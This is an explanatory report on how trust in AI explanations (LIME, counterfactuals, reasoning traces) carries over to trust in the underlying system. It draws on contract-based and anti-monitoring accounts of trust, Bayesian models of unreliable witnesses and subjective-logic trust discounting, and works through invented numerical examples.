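# Trust in AI explanations and how it carries over to trust in the system

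## Trust in a system and trust in its explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research develops ways to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. A modern model may pass an input through millions of numerical operations, none of which corresponds to a reason that a person could read. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models to help decide about loans, diagnoses and bail. An explanation is supposed to let people judge the output. A doctor who sees which symptoms led a program to predict flu can compare them with what she knows of the patient, and then accept or reject the prediction. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

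The explainer, meaning whatever produces an explanation, is usually a second algorithm, but sometimes it is the model itself or the company that runs it. A person who judges a system by its explanations is therefore trusting both the system and the explainer. Trust in one can also increase trust in the other (trust propagation). A convincing explanation can raise confidence in a poor model, and people may trust an explanation that nobody has checked because the model has a good record.

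### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the research uses an idea of trust from the study of organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts the risk of disappointment whether or not it can check. Vulnerability is central to this definition, because someone with nothing to lose can cooperate without trust.

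Mayer and colleagues had people at work in mind, and they limited their definition to parties who seem to act of their own will. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), extended the idea to autopilots, process controllers and other machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. That behaviour is reliance, in which the person follows, adjusts or rejects the output. The "willingness" in Mayer and colleagues' definition is closer to an intention than to an attitude in this scheme, but both definitions separate trust from the act. The two combine well enough for this report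 to define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's outputs because they expect those outputs to be good.

Trust in a system can differ from reliance on it, so a questionnaire and a log of decisions can give opposite pictures of the same person. Suppose a hospital buys a program that recommends doses. A pharmacist there trusts it and would give it top marks in a survey, but on a busy night it takes four minutes to load each patient's record, so she works from memory. A year later, she has seen the program make several bad recommendations and no longer trusts it, but she follows it nearly every time because the hospital now requires a written justification for every departure from the recommended dose. Lee and See describe the first situation, in which operators lack the time to use automation that they trust. Mayer and colleagues describe a situation similar to the second,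 in which outside controls produce cooperation between people who do not trust each other. Self-confidence can also affect reliance. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

Trustworthiness is the property of a system that would make trusting it right. For people, Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence (wishing the other person well) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). Lee and See use categories that suit machines better, namely performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An explanation is information about process. It should affect trust because someone who understands how a system works can estimate how it will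 perform in untested cases, though the estimate is only as good as the information about the process.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Trust that exceeds the system's reliability is overtrust. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person distinguishes between a system's components, trusting some and doubting others, instead of having a single level of trust for the whole system. Someone who never asks whether the explainer and the model deserve the same trust has very low functional specificity.

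### What an explanation can look like

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. A feature attribution gives each input a weight for or against the refusal. It might show that debt counted heavily and length of employment hardly at all. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) are two popular feature attribution methods. A saliency map does something similar for images by colouring the regions that most influenced the output. A rule-based approximation is a small set of if-then rules, such as "refuse if debt exceeds half of income", that gives nearly the same outputs as the model. A counterfactual describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as "with 4,000 euros less debt, the applicant would have got the loan". A free-text explanation gives the reason in ordinary sentences. A reasoning trace is the text that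 a language model writes before its answer, and users often see only a summary of it.

Most of these are post hoc explanations, which a separate process makes once the output already exists. LIME shows how such a process works. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier without looking inside. To explain why a model labels a photo "wolf", LIME first divides the photo into patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the photo with random patches greyed out, runs the model on each copy and records how strongly the model still predicts "wolf". Finally it fits a simple weighted sum of patches to those records, in which copies close to the original photo count for more. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation *g* that makes the following sum as small as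 possible:

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 \;+\; \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the model and *g* is a candidate explanation from a family *G* of simple models. *z* is an altered copy of the input *x*, and *z′* records which patches of *x* the copy keeps. The weight *w* is larger for copies closer to *x*. The first term penalises disagreement between the explanation and the model near *x*. The second term, *Ω*, penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of patches in the explanation, because a person cannot take in a list of several hundred.

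### The husky and the wolf

Much of the hope that explanations expose bad models comes from an experiment in the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

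They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two errors were a husky on snow, labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photos with LIME explanations and answered again. Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25, as judged by a majority of three independent evaluators.

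The result is striking, but the group was small and every student saw the photos twice. No comparison group took a second look without explanations, so it is hard to say how much of the change LIME produced. Other tests in the paper support the same conclusion. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One scored higher on the standard test (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but much lower on fresh web pages (57.3 per cent against 69.0), because it had learned from incidental features of the data such as e-mail headers. Workers who saw explanations were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages.

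All of this works only if the explainer describes the model correctly. It did in the wolf experiment, and Ribeiro and colleagues could know this because they had planted the flaw themselves, but the students could not. None of the students saw a misleading explanation, so the experiment did not test how they would have responded to one. Ribeiro and colleagues state the condition openly, writing that explanations help people to trust and use machine learning "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible".

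Another explainer might have summed up the same classifier in the rule "wolf if the fur is grey". If most of the grey animals happened to stand on snow, this rule could match the classifier's output on 54 of the 60 photos. Its fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same output as the model, would then be 90 per cent. Its faithfulness, meaning how far it identifies the factors that produced the output, would be nil, because fur colour played no part. The rule would still be plausible, since people often tell animals apart by their fur, and the students would probably have found no reason in it to lower their trust. "Snow at the bottom of the picture" is the faithful explanation, but its plausibility depends on the reader. People who have heard of classifiers that pick up on backgrounds will believe it at once, while others may suspect a fault in the explainer.

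Papers use these words differently. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "locally faithful", meaning that it agrees closely with the model near one input. This is fidelity in the sense just given, and it is what the formula above optimises. They tested faithfulness in the stricter sense separately, on sentiment classifiers simple enough for anyone to see which words, at most ten, decided each case. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to small, transparent models, but for a large neural network nobody has a list of the true reasons to check against.

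### Where trust can go wrong

Errors can enter in at least four places between a model and a person's opinion of it. One is the model itself, which may be bad, or may be right for reasons that won't always hold, as the wolf classifier was on the eight photos it got right.

The explainer may misdescribe the model. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", LIME cannot explain why by selecting patches of the image, because the tone covers the whole picture. Users sometimes sense this risk. In the user study of *MetaExplainer* (2025), a framework that generates several types of explanation for an AI system, more than 90 per cent of the 20 participants responded positively when asked whether it helped them build trust in the AI. Only 67 per cent were satisfied overall. These percentages mean little, because the group was tiny and the count of satisfied users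 included neutral answers. But the rest were dissatisfied chiefly because they had doubts about how the explainer itself worked, and those doubts made them hesitate to use the system for decisions.

The display may also leave out part of the explanation. An explainer may compute weights for every patch while the screen shows only the few largest, and a company may show users a summary of a reasoning trace but never the full text. Lee and See make the display a separate part of their model because people form beliefs from what it shows and seldom from the automation directly. Finally, the reader has to recognise a bad reason as bad. The LIME paper describes a medical model that relies on the patient's ID number, an error anyone can spot in a list of reasons. Subtler errors need an expert, and the students who noticed the image classifier's reliance on snow had training in this kind of mistake.

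*Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (2022) cites a finding by Dodge and colleagues, which predates current systems, that people who trust an explanation are more likely to trust the system it explains. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* (2022) argues that because algorithms also produce the explanations, trust in explanations is desirable only when something warrants it, such as a contract that states what the explainer can do.

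Papers on explainable AI mostly use the term "trust in explanations". A shorter name is meta-trust, meaning trust that an explanation correctly states why the system produced its output. The word has no settled meaning in the field, and "meta" can mislead. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) places ordinary trust calibration at a "meta level" because it concerns whether to delegate a choice to the AI rather than the choice itself. By that count, trust in the explanation is one level above that.

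### How researchers measure calibration

Researchers cannot observe calibrated trust directly, so most experiments infer it from reliance. A crude measure is how often people end up with the right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 16 reported this figure. It can hide overreliance. If a system is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts all its advice scores 90 per cent despite following the wrong advice every time it is given. Trust ratings do not solve this problem, since people can rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

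A better method separately counts how often people follow wrong advice (overreliance) and how often they reject right advice (underreliance). Schemmer and colleagues refined this method, and ten of the 22 experiments use their measures. In their procedure, a person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both, provide evidence of how well the person can tell good advice from bad.

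| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect reliance on the AI |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows in which the person kept the right answer. Suppose someone answers 100 questions and the AI is right on 80. On 60 questions both are right from the start, and on 10 both are wrong and stay wrong. On 20 only the AI is right, and the person switches to its answer on 15. On the remaining 10 only the person is right, and they keep their answer on 4. Accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent and relative AI reliance is 0.75, but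 relative self-reliance is only 0.4, because the person gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 6 of 10 cases. The older count would put overreliance at 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but in 10 of those the person's first answer was already wrong.

These measures require people to give their own answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 arranged this, but people at work often skip that step. Most of the participants were also laypeople or crowd workers. The measures also require a known correct answer. Benk and Sokol object that many real decisions don't have one, so experimenters replace them, without saying so, with better-defined decisions that do.

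The table also has no column for whether the explanation was right. Raees and Papangelis note that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation, and vice versa, and they credit Morrison and colleagues with extending the scheme to cover this. Without that extension, a person who switches to the right answer because of a false but persuasive explanation counts as relying correctly.

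## The contract proposal and what an explainer is trusted to do

People who say they trust an AI system seldom say what they trust it to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) built a philosophical account of trust around this detail. In their view, a person always trusts a system to keep a contract, an explicit or implicit expectation about what it will do. The same person can trust a system under one contract and distrust it under another. A year later, in *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say*, Natarajan and colleagues applied this account to explainers.

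### Trust in a contract

Like Mayer and colleagues, Jacovi and colleagues begin with vulnerability. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model is vulnerable to it if she thinks a wrong score could lead to a default and wants to avoid one. If she already knows the right answer, or if nothing depends on it, the question of trust doesn't arise. Many tasks in this field don't meet this condition. In ERASER, a collection of seven text datasets that researchers use to study explanations, Jacovi and colleagues judged that at most three tasks take enough effort to make people depend on a machine and are also ones where the machine's errors would do some harm.

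In this account, the purpose of trust is to let people anticipate what the system will do. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right only half the time, but an explanation reveals that it does well on salaried applicants and badly on the self-employed. A loan officer could then use its scores for salaried applicants and ignore the rest. The model is no more accurate than before, but she can now tell in advance where it is likely to be right. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that one can see the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than believing that it performs well in general.

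Correctness is only one possible contract. A person may also trust a model to protect private data or to treat applicants of different races equally, and evidence that it keeps one contract may not be evidence that it keeps another. Contracts also depend on context, since a medical model can do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others. Jacovi and colleagues suggest drawing contracts from the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, which include privacy, transparency and fairness.

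Under the proposal's full definition, a person trusts a model to a contract if they believe it can keep the contract and they accept being vulnerable to what it does. They distrust it if they believe it can't keep the contract and they refuse to be vulnerable to it. Someone with no opinion neither trusts nor distrusts the model.

### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose doctors trust a diagnostic program because its interface looks professional. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the doctors may well be right to expect good diagnoses. But they would trust the program just as much if somebody put a worse model behind the same interface, so their trust is unwarranted even if the program never fails. This is a stricter standard than calibration, because the doctors'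 trust does match the program's reliability, though only by luck.

The definition suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust in a system, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. An experiment that doesn't change the system can't show how much trust was warranted. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers reported the most trust when they saw full explanations, but they agreed with the AI most often when they saw only its review feedback. None of the AI's recommendations conflicted with the real outcome, so we can't tell whether the engineers would have trusted a bad system just as much.

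Jacovi and colleagues illustrate two kinds of cause for warranted trust with a doctor. A patient may trust her because she cites respectable studies for her advice, which is intrinsic trust, or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses, which is extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust in an AI model requires that the user understands how the model actually reasons and that this reasoning matches the user's prior beliefs about how it should reason. For example, a reader who thinks commas are irrelevant to a text's meaning will trust a text classifier more on learning that it ignores them. Extrinsic trust requires a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation, one the model could pass only if it could keep the contract. The evidence may come from test sets, the model's results in use, or experts who have examined it.

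Explanations could then do three things. They can make a model more trustworthy by adding a capability, as with the credit-scoring model that was no better than chance until somebody explained where it was right. They can also increase trust in a trustworthy model, or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one, as LIME seems to have done for the students who saw the wolf classifier. By this standard, an explanation method fails if it increases trust in every model it explains, although many papers on explainable AI give increased trust as their aim.

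### A contract for the explainer

Intrinsic trust depends on the user learning the model's true reasoning, but for most modern models the explainer's output is the user's only evidence of that reasoning. Natarajan and colleagues therefore ask what people should trust an explainer to do. "To explain the model" is too vague an answer, because a customer and an engineer need different explanations and no method can serve every purpose. They propose that the developers of each explainer state which uses people can and can't trust it for.

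One of their examples is a recourse method, which tells people what they would have to change to get a different decision. If the method is good, the applicant who was refused a loan can trust its advice about paying off debt. But an auditor shouldn't trust it to report errors in the model or to identify the features that mattered most. The advice can leave out the applicant's age, because the applicant can't change it, even if age weighed heavily in the refusal.

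The opposite mistake is possible with Scoped Anchors, a method that produces rule-based approximations. The rule "Refuse if debt exceeds half of income" may describe the bank's refusals well. But an applicant who takes it as advice might pay off debt until it is just under half of her income and then be refused again for another reason, because the rule doesn't describe when the model approves applications. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust a rule method to provide recourse.

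They also blame missing contracts for confused debates about explanation methods. The papers that introduced SHAP and counterfactual explanations focus on the mathematics, and neither states clearly what its method is for. Critics later objected that SHAP can't guide people's actions and that counterfactuals may not give people information they can act on. Both objections matter if the methods were meant to help people act, which their inventors never made clear.

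Natarajan and colleagues go further, arguing that it is always unwarranted to trust an algorithm to do something its developers don't claim it does. This departs from Jacovi and colleagues' definition and is probably too strict. If an independent laboratory showed that a recourse method reliably exposes one kind of model error, auditors who relied on that finding would trust the method because of its real ability, whatever its developers had promised.

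### Who writes the contract and who checks it

In Natarajan and colleagues' proposal, developers write the contract, and they have an interest in promising something easy to deliver. The rule "wolf if the fur is grey" from the earlier example would satisfy a contract for 90 per cent fidelity without being faithful. A user who sees the rule under the heading "Why the system decided this" will assume a contract for faithfulness. Jacovi and colleagues warn about this gap between the contract a developer intends and the one a user assumes, and ask developers to make their contracts explicit. Explicit contracts would help if users read them and the wording made clear what the method leaves out.

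Neither paper names anyone to check the contract. Checking is possible in principle, because under the contract account people can trust an explainer and still test it, unlike under accounts that define trust as not monitoring. But cases with known answers are hard to find. Jacovi and colleagues require evaluation cases to resemble those in which people will later trust the system, and the small, transparent models on which Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME don't resemble large neural networks. Planting a known flaw in a large model comes closer, but it tests the explainer only on flaws somebody has thought of.

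The account barely covers cases where the explainer is a company. Jacovi and colleagues treat trusting a model because one trusts its developer as trust between people. Their definition of warranted trust doesn't apply to that kind of trust, because people have intentions and luck can prevent them from doing what they promised. The same problem arises for a bank customer who reads a letter explaining a refusal, if the bank chose which of the explainer's reasons to include.

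Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson with no idea how a task should be done can't gain intrinsic trust from an explanation, even if the model is as simple as a small decision tree. A patient may understand that a program weighed two blood values against each other but have no idea whether it should have. She has to depend on experts who have examined the program, so her trust is extrinsic. The explanation may reassure her, but it gives her no grounds for trust. She can still recognize obvious errors herself, such as reliance on a patient's ID number.

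An experiment on loan approval, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Participants made 15 decisions with each of two AI systems, one better than the other. Average trust ratings rose from 2.98 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. The presence of explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust was calibrated across both systems. The study is preliminary, but it suggests that explanations most influence the people least able to judge them.

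### How much an explanation should raise trust in the system

Neither account specifies how much a good explanation should increase someone's trust in the output. The following illustration and its figures were invented for this report.

A system is right about 70 per cent of the time. An explainer gives an explanation for each output, which looks good or bad to the reader. The explainer is one of two kinds, and the reader doesn't know which. A faithful explainer gives the system's real reasons, which look good for 80 per cent of right outputs and 20 per cent of wrong ones. A merely persuasive explainer gives reasons that sound convincing whatever the system did, and these look good for 80 per cent of outputs, right or wrong.

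In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. A faithful explainer produces good-looking explanations for 560 of the right outputs and 60 of the wrong ones, so 560 of the 620 outputs with good-looking explanations, or 90 per cent, are right. A reader who is sure that the explainer is faithful should therefore raise her confidence in such an output from 70 to 90 per cent. A merely persuasive explainer produces good-looking explanations for 560 right outputs and 240 wrong ones. If she is sure that the explainer is of this kind, her confidence should stay at 70 per cent, because 560 out of 800 are right. If she thinks the two kinds of explainer are equally likely, she should expect good-looking explanations for 560 right outputs and 150 wrong ones, and her confidence should rise to 79 per cent.

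The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written here in terms of odds, with *G* for a good-looking explanation:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid G)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid G)}=\frac{P(G\mid \text{right})}{P(G\mid \text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

The first fraction on the right-hand side is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often good-looking explanations accompany correct outputs than incorrect ones.

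| Reader's view of the explainer | Wrong outputs with good-looking explanations | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the output is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly faithful | 20 per cent | 4 | 0.90 |
| Even odds | 50 per cent | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| Certainly just persuasive | 80 per cent | 1 | 0.70 |

Explanations for right outputs look good equally often in every row. The differences between rows come entirely from how often explanations look good for wrong outputs, so a developer who reports only that users like the explanations has left out the rate that matters. Experiments can estimate that rate by counting how often people accept wrong answers that come with explanations.

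A good-looking explanation should also make the reader slightly less confident that the explainer is faithful. A merely persuasive explainer produces good-looking explanations for 800 outputs in 1,000 and a faithful one for only 620, so the probability that the explainer is faithful drops from 0.50 to 0.44. A bad-looking explanation lowers the reader's confidence in the output to 0.48 but raises the probability that the explainer is faithful to 0.66, because a merely persuasive explainer produces bad-looking explanations less often than a faithful one.

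The same calculation applies to a layperson who can't tell good reasons from bad ones. A faithful explainer's account of a wrong output will look as good to her as its account of a right one, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 0.70, just as if the explainer were merely persuasive.

On these figures, checking an explainer's contract requires outputs known to be wrong. Faithful and merely persuasive explainers both give good-looking explanations for 80 per cent of right outputs, so tests on outputs known to be right can't distinguish them. On an output known to be wrong, a faithful explainer is four times as likely as a merely persuasive one to give a bad-looking explanation. Starting from even odds, one such result raises the probability that the explainer is faithful to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.94.

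### Unreliable witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same structure in the testimony of witnesses and the readings of instruments. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, consider an instrument that is either fully reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or no better than a randomiser. A randomiser gives a positive report with some fixed probability *a*, whatever the facts are. Let *h* be the probability of the hypothesis before the report and *r* the probability that the instrument is reliable. If a positive report directly concerns the hypothesis, the probability that the instrument is reliable becomes

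$$r' = \frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}$$

This is lower than *r* whenever *a* is greater than *h*. If a claim is 70 per cent likely and a randomiser would make it 80 per cent of the time, hearing it lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 0.50 to 0.47. If a randomiser would make it only half the time, the probability rises to 0.58. The same reasoning applies to the explainer in the illustration, although even a faithful explainer gives some good-looking explanations for wrong outputs. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, measure a source's reliability as one minus the inverse of the likelihood ratio. On that measure, the faithful explainer scores 0.75 and the merely persuasive one scores zero.

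Repeated positive reports can reduce trust in their source. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This happens mainly when people doubted the instrument from the start, a randomiser would often give positive reports, and the tests are weak. The reader in the illustration should become suspicious in a similar way. If she is sure that the system is right only 70 per cent of the time, and ten outputs in a row come with good-looking explanations, the probability that the explainer is faithful falls from 0.50 to about 0.07. An eleventh good-looking explanation should then raise her confidence in the output only to 0.71.

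People adjust their trust in a source according to what it tells them. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that participants revised their beliefs about a source's reliability according to how expected its claims were. *Whom to trust?* summarises the finding as plausible messages raising the source's credibility and implausible ones lowering it. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also supports Bovens and Hartmann's model of how people revise their judgements of reliability.

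This habit works well with ordinary witnesses, because uninformed people often say implausible things, but it works badly with an explainer whose developers have selected for plausibility. In that case *a* is high, and a plausible explanation should slightly lower trust in the explainer. That conclusion doesn't depend on an experiment, but these experiments don't show whether people would lower their trust in this way.

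Bovens and Hartmann's basic model also cannot represent a source that systematically misleads. Olsson's rival model can, as *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains in comparing the two. Suppose a company polished its explanations most where its system was weakest, so that they looked good for 90 per cent of wrong outputs. A good-looking explanation should then lower confidence in the output from 0.70 to 0.67.

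### Recommendations and discounting

In computer science, trust propagation means deriving new trust relationships from existing ones (Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*). In an example from *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang and Bhuiyan, 2008), Alice needs a car mechanic and asks Bob, who recommends David. Bob's trust in David is functional, because David will do the repair. Alice's trust in Bob is referral trust, because she trusts him only to recommend a mechanic, and Bob may not be able to repair cars himself.

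A user who judges an AI system by its explanations needs both functional trust in the system, which makes the diagnosis or scores the loan, and referral trust in the explainer, which describes the system. A good record of diagnoses supports functional trust but is little evidence that the explanations are true. The comparison with Bob, who tells Alice that David is good, is limited because most explainers give reasons and leave the verdict to the user, so the resulting trust also depends on the user's own judgement.

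Jøsang and Bhuiyan represent trust as an opinion with three parts, belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. A base rate *a* says how likely a good outcome is without specific evidence. (It has nothing to do with the randomiser's *a* above.) The expected probability of a good outcome is *b* + *au*. To pass an opinion along a chain, they discount it. If Alice's opinion of Bob is (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁) and Bob's opinion of David is (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂), then Alice's opinion of David is

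$$b=b_1b_2,\qquad d=b_1d_2,\qquad u=d_1+u_1+b_1u_2$$

Disbelief in Bob, the adviser, becomes uncertainty about David, the mechanic, because a bad adviser's praise isn't evidence that the mechanic is bad. Uncertainty also grows with the length of the chain. If every link has a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, belief falls to 0.81 after two links and 0.73 after three.

In the illustration, an explainer known to be faithful would justify a belief of 0.90 that the output is right, and the base rate is 0.70. With a referral trust of 0.50, discounting gives an expected probability of 0.80, slightly more than the 0.79 from Bayes' theorem. The results differ because the discounting rule keeps referral trust at 0.50, while the Bayesian reader lowers hers to 0.44 after seeing a good-looking explanation. Using 0.44 in the discounting rule also gives 0.79.

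The rule is still in use, and *PaTAS* (2025) applies it to trust in neural networks. However, an alternative discounting rule did better on both measures of accuracy in tests reported in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013). Another drawback of the original rule, described in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), is that discounting two opinions and then combining them gives a different result from combining them first.

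Suppose someone has a referral trust of 0.5 in an explainer that gives two explanations, each supporting a belief of 0.9 in the system. If she combines them and then discounts the result, her belief in the system is 0.47. If she discounts each one and then combines them, it is 0.62, because this treats one doubtful explainer as two independent advisers. Jøsang and Bhuiyan avoid this error by requiring each trust relationship to appear only once in a calculation.

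### Circular trust

Jøsang and Bhuiyan also forbid cycles of trust relationships, which people can easily form. Suppose a hospital has used a diagnostic program for two years with good results. A doctor there may say that she trusts the program's explanations because it is a good program, and that she trusts its diagnosis of today's patient because of the explanation.

The two years of good results are evidence for the program, but if she started at 0.70, that figure already includes them. Suppose she thinks the explainer has a 50% chance of being faithful. Today's explanation looks good, so her confidence rises to 0.79. She now thinks better of the program, rereads the explanation, finds it convincing and counts it a second time, which raises her confidence to 0.86. A third round raises it to 0.91, slightly more than even an explainer certain to be faithful could justify, though she has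 learned nothing since the first reading.

Trust in the program can distort the result even if she counts the explanation only once. Suppose the developers tested the explainer mostly on cases the program got right, so it is faithful for 80 per cent of right outputs but only 30 per cent of wrong ones. The overall probability that it is faithful is 0.65, up from 0.50. But good-looking explanations now accompany 62 per cent of wrong outputs instead of 50, so seeing one should raise her confidence to 0.75 instead of 0.79. Although the explainer is more trustworthy on average, it is less useful as a check on the program. If it were faithful 65 per cent of the time regardless of whether the output was right, a good-looking explanation would raise her confidence to 0.82.

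Bovens and Hartmann found this effect in their own model. A scientist who doubts an instrument consults an expert, who supplies a theory of why it works. If that theory is more likely to be true when the hypothesis under test is true, a positive result can leave the scientist less confident in the hypothesis than if she had never consulted the expert. The effect depends on the probabilities in the model, and for improbable hypotheses such a theory can make a positive result more convincing. A system that people already trust is more like a probable hypothesis, for which Bovens and Hartmann recommend independent support. One way to get it is calibration, as when archaeologists test a dating technique on objects with dates carved into them.

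Without outside evidence of this kind, more complicated mathematics doesn't seem to help. Merdes and colleagues ran large simulations of two models, Bovens and Hartmann's and Olsson's, that use the same reports to update both trust in a source and belief in its claims. They argue that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem of how to establish that a source is reliable when the main evidence is its own reports.

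Specialists may have shown something like circular trust in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), where they marked arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in recordings of patients. On average, they rated their trust at 7.3 for an AI without explanations, 8.8 for one with them, and 8.4 for their own scoring. One specialist said the explanations "were the confirmation for me". This was a proper check if the specialist compared the explanation with the recording, but it was circular if they took the explanation itself as confirmation, since it came from the AI they were checking. We can't tell from the comment which happened, but the study did find strong signs of misplaced trust in one participant, whose performance was also below par.

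## The anti-monitoring proposal and the regress of explanations

A doctor who reads an AI system's explanation before accepting its diagnosis is checking the system. On some accounts of trust, this means that she doesn't fully trust it. Ferrario and Loi (2022) develop such an account in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. They conclude that explanations doctors read at work give them no good reason to trust an AI system more, although these explanations may give patients a reason to trust doctors who use one.

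### Trust as the absence of checking

Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on someone or something with little or no monitoring. Monitoring is anything a person does, after deciding to rely on a system, to check whether it has done its job. A doctor can monitor a diagnostic program by discussing its diagnosis with a colleague, looking for bias in its training data or reading an explanation. The philosopher Onora O'Neill had already made a similar point about institutions in her 2002 BBC lectures, where she warned against trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter control, since control expresses a lack of trust.

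The account distinguishes three kinds of trust. Simple trust is a disposition to rely on a system without monitoring it, held without any belief about whether the system is trustworthy. Reflective trust is only the belief that it is trustworthy. Paradigmatic trust combines the two. A radiologist who accepts every output because she is too tired to think about it has simple trust. If she studies the program's record and concludes that the program is trustworthy, but keeps checking its outputs, she has reflective trust. If she then stops checking, she has paradigmatic trust.

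According to Ferrario and Loi, explainability fosters trust in an AI system if and only if it contributes to paradigmatic trust that is justified and warranted. As in the contract account, trust is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Explanations must justify and help cause the belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief must then cause the person to monitor less. A doctor doesn't meet this condition if she has read good test results but leaves the program unchecked only because she isn't free to supervise it, since her belief isn't the reason she doesn't check.

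Four imaginary physicians illustrate the possible combinations of belief and monitoring:

| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy** | A trained physician who knows the AI's error patterns: justified and warranted paradigmatic trust | A careful physician who thinks the AI works well only under supervision: reflective trust |
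| **Has no such belief** | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard praise from colleagues: simple trust or unwarranted paradigmatic trust | A newcomer who has never used the AI: very little trust or none |

Explanations would foster trust if they moved physicians into the top left-hand cell, but Ferrario and Loi doubt that they can. A hospital can measure a program's reliability without explanations, by testing it on cases with known answers. Explanations can help a doctor catch errors, but only if she reads them, and then she is monitoring more. Ferrario and Loi were slightly less sceptical in an earlier version of the paper, which Pedeferri (2021), in *The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"*, summarises as allowing that explainability justifies trust in a very limited number of interactions between physicians and medical AI.

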